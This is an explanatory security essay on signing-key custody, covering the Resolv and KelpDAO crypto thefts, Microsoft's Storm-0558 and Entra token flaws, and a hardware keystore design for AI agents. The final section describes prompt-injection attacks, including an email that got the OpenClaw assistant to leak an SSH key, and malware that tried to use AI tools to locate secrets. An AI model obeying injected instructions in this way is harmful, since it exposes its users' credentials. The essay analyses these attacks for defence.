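On 22 March 2026, attackers created 80 million units of USR, a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar per unit, and sold enough to take about $25 million. No AI agent took part, but Resolv, the company behind USR, relied on the same arrangement as a signing agent: an automated service decides what should happen, a KMS signs the instruction with a key it holds, and a relying party acts on any valid signature. The attackers got the KMS to sign for them, so they did not need to forge a signature.

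### How Resolv issued USR

USR is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer tries to keep its price at one dollar. Resolv backed it with other cryptocurrencies and with trades that offset changes in their prices. To get new USR, a customer deposited USDC, another dollar stablecoin, in a smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain and controls tokens by fixed rules. A Resolv server outside the blockchain calculated how much USR the deposit should buy and sent the contract a signed instruction to create, or "mint", that amount. The contract checked that the instruction came from an account with the SERVICE_ROLE permission. Amazon's KMS held that account's private key.

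*USR*, a page of Resolv's developer documentation, describes a closely related route with the same two steps. The customer states the smallest amount of USR they will accept, and the server completes the request in about a minute, using the market price of the deposit. *Resolv Protocol Incident Analysis*, by the smart contract auditor CertiK, reports that the contract enforced a minimum but no maximum. *Resolv wstUSR* (2026), a risk report by the investment protocol Yearn, adds that nothing tied the amount minted to the amount deposited, and that USR's minting function had no supply cap or rate limit.

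In the invoice example, the contract corresponds to the bank and Resolv's server to the policy service. The contract had a record of the deposit, so it could have compared the amounts and rejected an instruction to mint 50 million USR against $100,000. Because it didn't, anyone who could sign as SERVICE_ROLE could choose how much USR to mint.

### From a contractor's credential to the key's access policy

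Resolv published its account of the theft on 4 April, and Index.vn's *How Resolv Lost $25 Million* (2026) quotes from it. The intrusion began when attackers compromised a third party's project to which a contractor had once contributed. They then obtained a credential for the contractor's GitHub account, which gave them access to Resolv's code repositories.

Many companies use GitHub to build and deploy their software automatically, and the build jobs need credentials for the companies' servers. The attackers added a malicious build job that collected such credentials without triggering alarms on outbound traffic. They then removed their own access to the repository to leave fewer traces. They used the stolen credentials to enter Resolv's cloud account and spent several days exploring it.

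At that point the attackers still could not sign anything. Existing access controls blocked several of their attempts to gain more privileges. Eventually they found a way to use a higher-privileged role that could manage policies, and with it rewrote the minting key's access policy to give themselves permission to sign.

The table lists the main events of that night, as reported by CertiK, Index.vn, Live Bitcoin News' *Inside Resolv’s $25M Crypto Breach and the 80M USR Mint Attack*, and The Block's *Resolv's USR stablecoin depegs after attacker mints 80 million unbacked tokens* (2026).

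| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:50 | The attackers deposit 100,000 USDC |
| 02:21 | They mint 50 million USR against it |
| 02:38 | USR falls to 2.5 cents on its main exchange |
| By about 03:20 | Resolv's monitoring flags the first mint |
| 03:41 | The attackers mint another 30 million USR |
| 05:15 | Logs show the attackers still active in the cloud account |
| 05:16 | Resolv pauses its contracts |
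| 05:30 | Resolv revokes the stolen credentials |

Resolv required only one signature to mint any amount of USR, but stopping the minting required signatures from several people. This was part of the reason the pause took almost three hours. Collecting the signatures took about an hour, according to *Reflections on the Resolv Protocol Exploit* (c4lvin, 2026), an analysis for a crypto research firm.

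### Whether the attackers copied the key

Resolv's later account of the theft suggests that the attackers never had a copy of the private key. They tried repeatedly to get permission to sign with it, then edited the KMS's access policy to obtain that permission. A thief with a copy could have signed on their own machine, so these steps make sense only if the attackers needed the KMS to produce the signatures. On the day of the theft, Resolv had blamed a "compromised private key", according to TechNadu's *Resolv DeFi Breach Results in $24.5 Million Theft*. CertiK also wrote that the attackers had gained access to the key.

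Someone very probably used Resolv's key without permission rather than extracting it. Rekt's *Resolv Labs*, an anonymous but detailed account, quotes an observer who summed up Resolv's threat model as "the key won't leak" and added that it did. If the attackers worked through the KMS, however, the theft succeeded without the key leaking. A review that looked only for ways to extract the key could have passed Resolv's system.

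If the attackers had no copy of the key, revoking the stolen credentials and restoring the access policy was enough to stop them. Resolv also removed the key's SERVICE_ROLE permission, so the attackers could not have minted more USR even with a copy.

### What the KMS protects and who can change its access policy

If this reading is right, the KMS worked as designed. It kept the private key secret and refused callers that its policy did not permit. CertiK lists the usual reasons for keeping such keys in a KMS: protection comparable to an HSM, control over who can request signatures, a log of every use, automatic backups, and signing without a person present. None of these involves checking whether the content being signed is correct.

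A KMS usually can't check this. For a blockchain transaction, software typically sends it only the 32-byte digest, which looks equally random whether the transaction mints 100,000 USR or 50 million. The KMS checks the caller's permission against a policy that people with the right privileges can edit.

The access policy is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and so is everyone who can change it. At Resolv, several parties could change it directly or had access that could help someone else do so:

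- the role that could manage policies, and every person or program able to act in that role;
- the cloud account's administrators, who can normally create such a role or give it to someone;
- the build system, which had access to credentials for the cloud account;
- anyone who could add a build job to the repositories, including through the contractor's GitHub account;
- the third-party project, whose compromise exposed the contractor's credential;
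- Amazon, which runs the KMS (there is no suggestion that it was at fault).

Some of these parties are only indirectly connected to the key, and a diagram of the minting system would probably have left them out. Moving the key to a better HSM would not have removed any of them from the list, except perhaps Amazon. Resolv could have shortened it by keeping the power to edit key policies in a separate cloud account that build credentials could not reach, or by requiring two people to approve each change. The drawback of these measures is that an engineer who needs to fix a broken policy at night has to wake a colleague.

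Resolv plans to replace its stored build credentials with temporary ones that an identity provider issues to each build job. Attackers would then have no long-lived secret to steal, but a malicious build job could still get a temporary credential unless the rules limited which jobs can receive one. The arrangement also depends on the identity provider keeping its signing key safe.

Outside reviews had given Resolv little warning. Its website advertised 14 audits by five firms, according to The Block, and the company offered up to $500,000 to anyone who reported a serious flaw. However, c4lvin notes that most projects exclude attacks that need an administrator's stolen key from audits and rewards. The proofs for Authenticated Workflows and CONTINUITY make a similar exclusion. Days before the theft, Resolv's risk manager had published an assessment that discussed this type of attack and still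 praised the company's "institutional rigor".

### $200,000 in and about $25 million out

Published figures for the attackers' total deposits range from $100,000 to $300,000. QuillAudits' *Resolv Labs $25M Exploit* (2026) lists three deposits of $100,000 each. The blockchain shows three requests of that size, but c4lvin found that the second came from an ordinary customer, who received about 100,000 USR as expected. The attackers therefore deposited $200,000, although c4lvin's summary gives $300,000. The customer's successful request suggests that Resolv's server kept working while the attackers used its key, so there was no outage to alert the staff.

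Estimates of the loss differ mainly because of their dates and what they include. The Block reported on 22 March that the attackers held 11,409 ether, worth about $23.7 million, plus $1.1 million in unsold tokens. CertiK's figure of $26.8 million uses prices from two days later, when the ether was worth $24.8 million, and includes about $2 million in unsold tokens that it found in two wallets. Resolv later froze and destroyed the unsold tokens, so the ether is the better measure of what the attackers kept.

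Resolv removed about 46 million of the 80 million USR from circulation, so the attackers sold about 34 million, at an average of roughly 70 cents. The first mint alone created 50 million, so they could have taken the same amount without the second. QuillAudits, which sells monitoring, estimates that stopping the attack after the first mint would have limited the loss to about $8 million. It gives no calculation, and the figure looks like a third of $25 million, as if there had been three equal mints. A faster pause would have helped if it had stopped the attackers from selling, but blocking only the second mint might have saved very little.

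### A limit tied to the deposit

The contract could not have told that the request to the KMS was dishonest, since the signature was genuine. It could have compared the amount with the deposit. QuillAudits proposes a rule of this kind:

minted amount ≤ deposit × (1 + tolerance)

With a tolerance of 1%, a deposit of $100,000 could produce at most 101,000 USR. The attackers' two deposits would have gained them $2,000 in total, and they would have had to deposit $2.5 billion to take $25 million.

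This was the best check available to Resolv because it relied on a fact that the attackers could not change by controlling the key. However, the contract needs a price for each token it accepts. A fixed price is simple but dangerous when the market moves. After the theft, some lending services still valued USR at a dollar and lent money against it. By c4lvin's account, traders exploited this to drain about $6.2 million from lenders on one platform, Morpho. A live price feed avoids that problem but adds the feed and its operators to the trusted computing base.

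The location of the check also matters. Yearn found that several accounts and contracts had permission to mint USR, including a group wallet that Resolv gave unlimited minting power on the day of the theft. A check in the contract the attackers used would not have covered that wallet, but a limit in the token's minting function would apply to every route. Such a limit would meet Anderson's requirement that nothing may bypass the monitor.

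### Supply limits and delays

A cap on the total supply might not have stopped this theft. Yearn recorded about 351 million USR in existence on 9 February, and c4lvin gives about 102 million just before the attack. If Resolv had set a cap of 400 million in early February and left it there, the attackers could have minted nearly 300 million.

A daily limit on how much the contract can mint would have worked better. With a limit of 5 million USR, the attackers could have taken at most about $5 million on the first day, and probably less as the price fell. The drawback is that a large customer may have to wait on a busy day. Somebody also needs the power to raise the limit, and an attacker who gains that power can remove the protection. If the minting key could raise the limit, the limit would not stop anyone who could use that key.

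Resolv could also have delayed large mints. It took almost three hours to pause its contracts after the first mint, so a four-hour delay would have given its staff time to cancel, provided the alarm went off when the instruction arrived. The attackers might have split the 80 million into many mints just below the threshold for a delay, so a delay works best with a daily limit. Customers would lose the one-minute service, and the value of their deposits could change while they waited.

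Radar Digital's *Sovryn blocks seven withdrawals after attacks on DeFi protocol* reports that in November, a 24-hour delay at Sovryn, another financial protocol, blocked seven suspicious withdrawals after an attack. Delays can also slow the defenders. Resolv's rules imposed a 72-hour wait on contract upgrades, and CryptoNinjas' *Resolv Burns 46M USR After $80M Exploit* reports that Resolv needed such an upgrade to freeze about 36 million of the attackers' USR.

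Delays therefore make sense for actions that release money or loosen a rule, but people should be able to stop the system quickly. c4lvin cites an analyst who suggested that many team members should each be able to pause Resolv alone. One careless or dishonest employee could then halt the business for a while, but could not use the pause to mint USR.

Resolv says it is adding mint caps, price checks and an automatic pause.

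### A second signer

QuillAudits recommends requiring several parties to contribute to each signature. At Resolv, this would have helped only if the role the attackers used to rewrite the first key's access policy could not also rewrite the second's. If both keys had been in the same cloud account under the same administrators, the attackers could have edited both policies.

A useful second signer for Resolv would have been a separate service, in another cloud account with different administrators. It would read the deposit directly from the blockchain and sign only if the mint amount matched. Resolv would have to maintain two services, and minting would stop whenever either was down. If each worked 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, minting would be available 99.8% of the time. Human signers would be too slow for routine mints, since Resolv's took about an hour to approve an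 emergency pause.

That service would make the same comparison as a limit tied to the deposit, which the contract can enforce at much lower cost. A second signer is more valuable when the relying party cannot check the key fact itself, such as whether the goods were delivered in the invoice example. Similarly, a contract on one blockchain cannot check what has happened on another, and the KelpDAO theft took place in a system with this limitation.

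### KelpDAO and its single verifier

KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH and let holders move it between blockchains. A contract on Ethereum held rsETH and released it when it received a message from another blockchain instructing it to do so. KelpDAO confirmed that these messages were genuine using a system from the company LayerZero, in which one or more verifiers check and sign each message. KelpDAO had configured only one verifier, which LayerZero ran.

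On 18 April 2026, attackers used a forged message to take 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification of software, stresses in *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) that the contract worked exactly as designed.

The KelpDAO attackers got the verifier to sign a forged message without having its key or permission to use it. According to a later report by LayerZero, they took over two of the servers that the verifier used to read the other blockchain, and altered them to send false data to the verifier and correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools. They also flooded an outside data provider with traffic, so that the verifier had to rely on the two servers they controlled. A stricter access policy would not have helped KelpDAO, because the key's legitimate user signed the false message, whereas at Resolv attackers used a key without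 permission.

The two companies disagreed about who was to blame. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) blamed KelpDAO's choice of a single verifier. KelpDAO replied that LayerZero's own guides recommended this setup to new users, and cited an analysis that found it in 47% of about 2,665 active applications. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* reports that LayerZero later conceded it had not policed what its verifier was securing. But Whale Alert's *LayerZero report* (2026) says LayerZero found that KelpDAO had once required two verifiers and then reduced the number to one, which would mean KelpDAO had not simply kept a default. LayerZero now refuses to sign for applications that rely on a single verifier.

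A second verifier would probably have prevented the theft if it had read the other blockchain through different servers. If it had used the same two servers, it would have received the same false data and might well have signed too. The $292 million would also have been safe if the single verifier had stopped signing once it lost its outside data provider. However, transfers would then have stopped whenever that provider was unavailable, and anyone able to flood it with traffic could have shut down the bridge.

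## Storm-0558 and the stolen Microsoft signing key

In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. With the key, the group could sign for itself, whereas the attackers at Resolv and KelpDAO got someone else's service to sign for them. The key belonged to Microsoft's login system, so the organisations whose email the group read had never held it and could not replace it.

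### How one provider's key opens many services

An identity provider is a service that checks who a user is and confirms it to other services. When an employee logs in through Microsoft's provider, Entra ID, it issues an access token, a short signed record that names the user, the issuer, the service the token is for and the time it expires. The employee's software then sends the token to, say, the mail service, which should:

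1. find the public key that the token refers to in the provider's published list;
2. check the signature with that key;
3. check that this key may sign for the issuer and type of account named in the token;
4. check that the token is meant for this service and has not expired.

A forger can write whatever the fourth step requires, so only the second and third steps can stop a forged token. The forger also doesn't need a password or a second login factor, because the provider checks those before it issues a token.

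Agents can log in the same way. Entra gives them their own identities with human sponsors. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026) reports that a sponsor's role can pass automatically to someone else when the sponsor leaves the company. When an agent acts for an employee, it exchanges tokens from Entra for a new one. Entra Diff (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes August guidance on which recipient each of these tokens must name. These rules make it harder to use a token with the wrong recipient, but they depend on Entra's signature being genuine.

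If the policy service in the invoice example identifies callers by their Entra tokens, anyone with a key it accepts as Entra's could sign a token in the invoice agent's name and request payments within the agent's limits. They could also sign one in the name of the administrator who edits the supplier list. Microsoft's signing keys are therefore part of the agent's trusted computing base, along with the Microsoft software and staff that handle them.

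### What the attackers read

The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of government and industry members, investigated for the US Secretary of Homeland Security. It found that Storm-0558 had entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of those accounts in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns.

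The attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and the Board gives no total for all victims. It says the attackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. That is slightly longer than the 40 days between 15 May, when the first access Microsoft identified took place, and 24 June, when Microsoft invalidated the key. The intrusion may have begun before 15 May, since Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for only 30 days.

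State Department analysts noticed unusual access to the department's mail systems on 15 June, which no token check had flagged. The next day, a rule the analysts had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts, and the department contacted Microsoft. The rule used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, which few if any other victims had. Microsoft at first assumed that the attackers had stolen a password or taken over a device. It realised ten days after the department's report that they were using tokens its identity system had never issued.

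A mail server that has only a token and a list of public keys cannot detect that the token was signed with a stolen key. Microsoft was able to detect this by comparing the tokens in use with its own record of the tokens it had issued. This comparison is a good way to detect the theft of a key, because the owner has no record of the signatures a thief makes with a copy. After Microsoft withdrew the key, it also knew that any further attempt to sign with it came from the attackers, who did try.

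### Why a consumer key opened government mailboxes

Microsoft had separate identity systems for consumers and for organisations, each with its own signing keys. The stolen key, created in 2016, belonged to the consumer system (MSA) and should have worked only for personal accounts such as Hotmail.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how the stolen key came to work for both consumer and enterprise accounts. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys of the two systems in one shared list, because customers wanted applications that accepted both kinds of account. It updated its documentation to say which keys were valid for which accounts, but the software library it gave developers checked only the signature. Developers had to check for themselves that the key was valid for the account. When Microsoft's mail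 systems switched to the shared list in 2022, their developers assumed the library did all the checking. The mail service therefore skipped the third step in the list above and accepted tokens signed with a consumer key for enterprise mailboxes.

In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, the consumer key "spoke for" only the consumer identity system. The cryptography worked correctly, but Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, treated the key as if it also spoke for the enterprise system.

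The Board concluded that the key and the flaw together gave the attackers access to essentially any Exchange Online account. Microsoft was confident that the attackers had used the key only on mail. They could also have used it on other applications that relied on Microsoft's identity provider, including some made by other companies, if those applications accepted consumer accounts or made the same mistake in checking tokens. Such applications could easily have included tools used by an AI agent.

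### What nobody has established about the theft

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 got the key. One was that an insider stole it during its creation, and another involved a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography. When the Board finished its review, nine months after the discovery, Microsoft had not proved any of them.

In September 2023 Microsoft had published an apparent explanation of how the key was stolen. A consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, called a crash dump. Microsoft said that a software error had left the key in the dump, and that staff had moved the dump to a less protected network for debugging. Storm-0558 then took over an engineer's account that had access to it. Microsoft had no logs showing that the attackers had copied the dump, but said this was the most probable way they had obtained the key.

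Microsoft corrected the post in March 2024 to say that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that staff mistakes had let the key leave the protected signing environment, and that the attackers had then reached it through an engineer's account. The Cyber Safety Review Board criticised the delay because Microsoft had admitted to the Board in November 2023 that the post was wrong.

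Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks and given one of its engineers a corporate login, which the engineer used on a device that the attackers probably already controlled. Microsoft believes that this break-in led to the theft of the key, but has no direct evidence. The Board could not rule out that the attackers had also taken other keys. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) still referred to the methods that "we suspect the actor used".

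Because of this uncertainty, Microsoft can close every route it has thought of and still not know whether it has closed the one the attackers used.

### Custody and scope

The intrusion was possible only because Microsoft lost control of the key and its mail service failed to check what the key was allowed to sign. The table shows how the outcome depends on each failure.

| Custody of the key | Check on its scope | What forged tokens could open |
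|---|---|---|
| Failed | Failed | Personal accounts and essentially any Exchange Online mailbox (the actual case) |
| Failed | Working | Personal accounts only |
| Working | Failed | Nothing, though the flaw would have stayed in the mail service |
| Working | Working | Nothing |

A working scope check would have stopped the attackers from using this key to read the 22 organisations' mailboxes, but they could still have read the 503 personal accounts. Keeping the key secure would have protected both groups, but that is much harder to guarantee. A key can leak in many ways over seven years, whereas a developer can test the scope check in an afternoon by sending the mail service a token signed with the wrong key.

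Retiring the key on time could also have prevented the attack. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. The enterprise system replaced its keys automatically, but staff replaced the consumer keys by hand, and they stopped in 2021 after the manual process was linked to a major cloud outage. Microsoft had no alarm for the age of active keys. If it had withdrawn the 2016 key and services had stopped accepting it, a copy would have been useless by 2023. A crash in April 2021 might then have exposed a newer key, but regular replacement would probably have retired that one too before the attack.

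The Board called the intrusion preventable and noted that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

### What Microsoft has changed

Soon after the discovery, Microsoft (2023) released updated token-checking libraries and encouraged customers to install them at their next security maintenance. In November 2023 it started the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft planned to move its identity signing keys into HSMs and confidential computing, which would keep them encrypted even during use.

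Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) states that the HSM part is complete for Microsoft's public and US government clouds. HSMs there generate, store and automatically replace the keys that sign access tokens for both Entra and consumer accounts. The report adds that all the keys then in use came from the new system. Any older access-token keys that Storm-0558 may have taken are therefore no longer current in those clouds.

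An HSM protects the key but not the software that decides which tokens to sign. Microsoft has therefore been moving its signing services to confidential virtual machines, which are TEEs large enough to hold a whole operating system. It had finished moving the consumer service by April 2025. According to Microsoft's later summary of its November 2025 report, about 95% of the virtual machines that sign tokens for Entra had moved too.

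| Microsoft's report | Signing keys and services | Entra tokens for Microsoft's own apps checked by standard libraries |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | HSM storage and automatic replacement complete in public and US government clouds | 73% |
| April 2025 | Consumer signing service in confidential virtual machines; Entra's move under way | 90% |
| November 2025 | About 95% of Entra's signing machines moved | More than 94% |

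All these figures come from Microsoft. The last column counts tokens, so a few busy services such as mail could account for most of the total. The remaining 6% could be spread across many small or old services with their own code for checking tokens, and an attacker needs only one that checks them incorrectly. The figures leave out customers' applications, whose owners have to update their libraries themselves.

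By September 2024, Microsoft had also added detection of forged tokens to its standard libraries, but was making only limited use of it. By November 2025, it reported "high coverage for critical tokens" for stateful validation, in which a service checks the token using stored information as well as the token's contents. It had also divided many types of key more finely, so that each covers less.

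Microsoft's latest report, *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), has a summary that counts three objectives as having reached their target and three more as nearly complete, but it doesn't identify them or update the figures in the table. The accompanying post, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), sets a goal of moving critical products and services to post-quantum cryptography by 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems sooner. The timing could matter for signing keys, because an attacker who could compute a private key from the published public key would not need to extract it from an HSM.

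Companies whose agents log in through Entra still depend on Microsoft's HSMs, its signing software and the people who can change that software. An attacker who took over the signing service might get it to sign false tokens without extracting a key, much as the Resolv attackers did with a KMS. The companies also depend on every service that accepts the tokens to check them properly.

### The actor-token flaw of 2025

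In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to become an administrator in almost any organisation that used Entra, without stealing a key. The method, described in *One Token to rule them all*, relied on a flaw in how an old Microsoft service checked tokens.

Entra keeps each organisation's users and settings in a separate directory called a tenant. Some of Microsoft's own services, such as Exchange, sometimes need to act for a user when they contact another service. To do this, they could get an "Actor token", which Entra signed and which was valid for 24 hours. Exchange would place it inside a second, unsigned token that named the user. The receiving service was supposed to rely on the signed Actor token as proof that Exchange could act for users in that tenant.

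Mollema obtained an Actor token in his own test tenant and put a different tenant's identifier in the unsigned part. He sent the result to Azure AD Graph, an old interface for managing Entra directories, expecting a rejection. Instead, the service returned an error that the user did not exist, which meant it had accepted the token. When he tried again with the identifier of a real user in another of his test tenants, he got that tenant's data.

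An attacker would have needed only the victim's tenant identifier, which is public, and a user's internal number. Entra assigned these numbers in sequence, so Mollema estimated that guessing one would take minutes to hours. The attacker could then look up the administrators and impersonate one of them. Reading the directory this way left no logs in the victim's tenant. Changes usually left a record, but it showed the administrator's username beside the display name "Exchange".

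Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. Microsoft found no sign in its internal records that anyone had abused it. The public notice followed in September, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) lists the flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. SecurityWeek quotes Microsoft's statement that the flaw "requires no customer action to resolve". Customers could not have done much anyway, since the tokens bypassed their access rules in Entra.

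Better key storage would not have helped, because Entra's signature on the Actor token was genuine. The mistake resembles the one in 2023, when Exchange Online accepted a consumer key for enterprise accounts. This time, Azure AD Graph accepted a signed statement about one tenant as authority over another. Token-checking code therefore belongs in the trusted computing base even when every key is safe. Practical 365's *Death by Token* points out that the flaw had gone unnoticed through more than a year and a half of the Secure Future Initiative. In April, Microsoft had reported that standard libraries checked 90% of Entra tokens for its own apps.

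Using separate signing keys might have limited the damage. Mollema could not test Microsoft's separate national clouds, but he thought an attack on them from the public cloud would probably have failed because they use their own signing keys. Within the public cloud, the only safeguard separating one customer from another was a tenant check, and it was missing.

In the invoice example, an attacker with administrator rights in the company's tenant could have added a new credential to the agent's identity and logged in as the agent. Entra would then have issued genuine tokens, which would have passed even a perfect check of signature and scope. The attacker could also have defeated a second approver for payments if that approver logged in through Entra. A useful second approver would need a login or signing key that no Entra administrator could reset, and the company would have to protect and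 replace that login or key itself.

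## A hardware keystore that signs for an AI agent

A company can store a signing key in its own hardware, out of its identity provider's reach, but few agents work this way. Most sign software changes, documents and releases with private keys kept in files or memory, where any program running beside the agent can read them. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes a design that moves the key into hardware. This stops attackers from copying the key, but a misled agent can still request a signature on the wrong document, so most of the design checks what the agent asks the hardware to sign.

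Sambrook and Sovio work at Huawei's system security laboratory in Helsinki. According to Sambrook's project poster, *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing*, the laboratory works on key storage for Huawei's phones and laptops, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Keys that any program on the machine can read

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. Kurmi (2025) reports in *s1ngularity* that these versions stayed up for just over five hours. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025), they searched the victim's computer for credentials and posted what they found in a GitHub repository under the victim's account.

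GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) counts 2,349 distinct credentials in 1,079 of these repositories and treats each repository as one compromised machine. About half of the credentials still worked when GitGuardian checked them. On 28 August, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets.

The malware also tried to use AI tools, which a third of the machines had installed, to list files worth stealing. GitGuardian found that this worked on only 95 of the 366 machines where the malware tried it, apparently because many of the tools refused. Wiz's *s1ngularity* reports hundreds of successes. The refusals gave victims limited protection, because the malware also searched the disk itself.

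A hardware keystore would have protected only some of what the attackers took. The malware looked for SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other machines, and these can stay in hardware because they only need to produce signatures. But GitHub tokens, npm tokens and OpenAI keys were among the credentials it found most often. These are bearer credentials, which a program must send to the service each time it uses them, so they can't stay in a device that never reveals them.

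OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can read files and run commands on its user's computer, leaked keys in two ways in early 2026. On 27 January, when it was still called Clawdbot, Matvey Kukuy emailed it a prompt injection and asked it to check its mail. It gave him an OpenSSH private key. ForkLog's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Clawdbot AI Agent for Cryptocurrency Theft* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he says the attack took five minutes. Kukuy played both the attacker and the user, so this was a demonstration, and he runs a company that sells a more secure alternative.

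The other leak was a real theft. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks credential-stealing malware, found that an infection had copied a victim's OpenClaw folder, including a token for connecting to the assistant and a file with the private key that the device used to sign messages. The malware took files with certain extensions and folder names, and the assistant's files happened to match, although it wasn't targeting OpenClaw. The Hacker News' *Infostealer steals OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) quotes Hudson Rock as saying the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, a product that criminals have used since 2018.

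Sambrook and Sovio conflate the two leaks. They write that OpenClaw lost keys to an email injection in under five minutes, but the news article they cite is about the malware. The distinction matters because a better model can resist the email but can't stop malware like Vidar, which reads the file without going through the model. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, describes a challenge in which about 6,000 emailed attempts failed to get a secret out of an OpenClaw agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with explicit instructions never to reveal credentials in response to an email.

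Better software storage reduces the exposure of keys but doesn't eliminate it. A company can keep its keys in a software vault, but the vault sends the key to the program that needs it, which then holds it in memory. A company can also pass the key to an isolated container only when the program runs, so that the key is never written to disk, but someone with enough privileges can still read the container's memory.

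### What PKCS#11 protects

PKCS#11 is a standard set of commands for using HSMs, TPMs and smart cards. A program that wants a signature goes through these steps:

1. It logs in to the device with a PIN.
2. It searches for the key it wants and gets back a handle, which is a number that refers to the key and contains no part of it.
3. It sends the device the handle and the data to sign.
4. The device computes the signature internally and returns it.

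The handle is useless outside the session, so an agent that leaks it reveals nothing of value. The owner can also mark a key as "sensitive" or "unextractable", and the device will then not reveal the key's secret parts in plain text (Cryptsoft, *Private key objects*).

The standard offers much less protection against misuse. OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 2.40* warns that a rogue application can easily obtain the PIN, since the PIN may pass through the operating system, and that it may change commands on their way to the device. Neither attack exposes a key marked sensitive, but once a user has logged in, the standard doesn't limit which operations they perform. The owner can require the PIN for every use of a key, though this setting is off by default. Even with it on, the PIN confirms only that someone wants a signature, not which document they want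 signed.

These limits were tolerable when the caller was a person or a fixed program. An agent's requests depend on whatever it has just read, which may include an attacker's instructions. If the agent asks for a signature on the wrong contract, the device still signs it, because the session is valid and the PIN is correct.

This is a confused deputy, a problem Hardy named in *The Confused Deputy* after an incident at the computing company Tymshare in the 1970s. Tymshare's customers used a compiler that had permission to write to files in its own directory, because it kept statistics there on which programming language features people used. The system's billing file was in the same directory. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and if one named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the bills. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission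 to write to that file. The University of Texas at Austin's *The Confused Deputy* explains that the compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and used the system's authority for the user's request.

A signing agent likewise gets its right to request signatures from the operator, while the name of the file to sign may come from text the agent reads. Moving the key into hardware doesn't change either source.

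### The five layers

Sambrook and Sovio put a program called the Agent Kernel between the agent and the keystore. It is ordinary policy software written in Python, unrelated to the operating system's kernel. The agent reaches it through MCP. A request must pass four layers of checks before it reaches the hardware, which is the fifth layer.

1. *Identity.* The operator registers the agent in advance, with its public key and a list of the tools it may use. An unregistered agent can't open a session.
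2. *Session.* Each conversation gets its own encrypted token, which the agent obtains by using up a one-time key. The token holds the agent's identity, its permitted tools, a maximum number of signatures, an expiry time and the exact words of the user's request. The software fixes those words before the agent reads anything from outside, and the agent cannot change them afterwards.
3. *Fixed rules.* The policy software checks that the tool is on the list and that the agent has signatures left. If the operator has committed to a document, it also checks that this is the document to be signed. It marks the session as tainted if the agent has fetched a web page.
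4. *A language-model judge.* A second model compares the user's request with the action the agent is about to take, and answers "approve", "block" or "unsure".
5. *Hardware.* The keystore signs and returns only the signature.

The fourth layer involves a human operator. If the judge blocks a request, the request fails immediately and no one is notified. If the judge's verdict is uncertain or the session is tainted, the software prompts the operator for a decision. It also does this whenever the operator has not committed to a document, even if the judge has approved the request. If no one responds in time, the request fails.

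The commitment in the third layer does most of the work. Before the agent starts, the operator computes the SHA-256 hash of the document *d* that they want signed, and registers it with the policy software:

*h* = SHA-256(*d*)

When the agent asks for a signature on a document *m*, the software signs only if SHA-256(*m*) equals the registered hash *h*. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different document with the same hash. The comparison takes less than a millisecond and doesn't depend on what the agent has read, the reasons it gives, or which model it runs on. The agent's tools don't include the command that registers the hash, so an injected instruction can't make the agent replace the hash.

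The operator must compute the hash before the agent reads its email. Otherwise, an injection might change the document first, and the hash would protect the attacker's version.

### A patch approved in advance and a patch not yet written

Sambrook and Sovio illustrate the limits of this with a coding agent that fixes a bug and records the change in Git, which tracks versions of software.

In one version of the example, a developer has already reviewed an exact patch and wants the agent only to apply it. The developer commits to the patch's hash beforehand, so nobody has to approve anything during the task. If the agent then opens a file containing a hidden instruction to add a back door, it may obey, but the result will have a different hash and the policy software will refuse to sign it.

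In the other version, the developer asks the agent to find the bug and fix it. The patch can't be hashed beforehand because the agent hasn't written it yet. The judge reviews the request, and then a person has to decide. The protection is weaker for this second task, even though an agent is much more useful for it.

Sambrook and Sovio suggest committing to a recipient and an amount before an agent reads an invoice, which is possible for only some payments. In the invoice example, it works if the company has already sent the supplier a purchase order for $4,800. The purchasing department could commit to the payee, the account number and the amount when it placed the order. An injected instruction could not then redirect the money, even to another supplier on the approved list. This rule is much tighter than a $5,000 limit. But if the invoice is for an electricity bill, the company learns the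 amount from the invoice, so the person approving the payment would again have to check it by hand.

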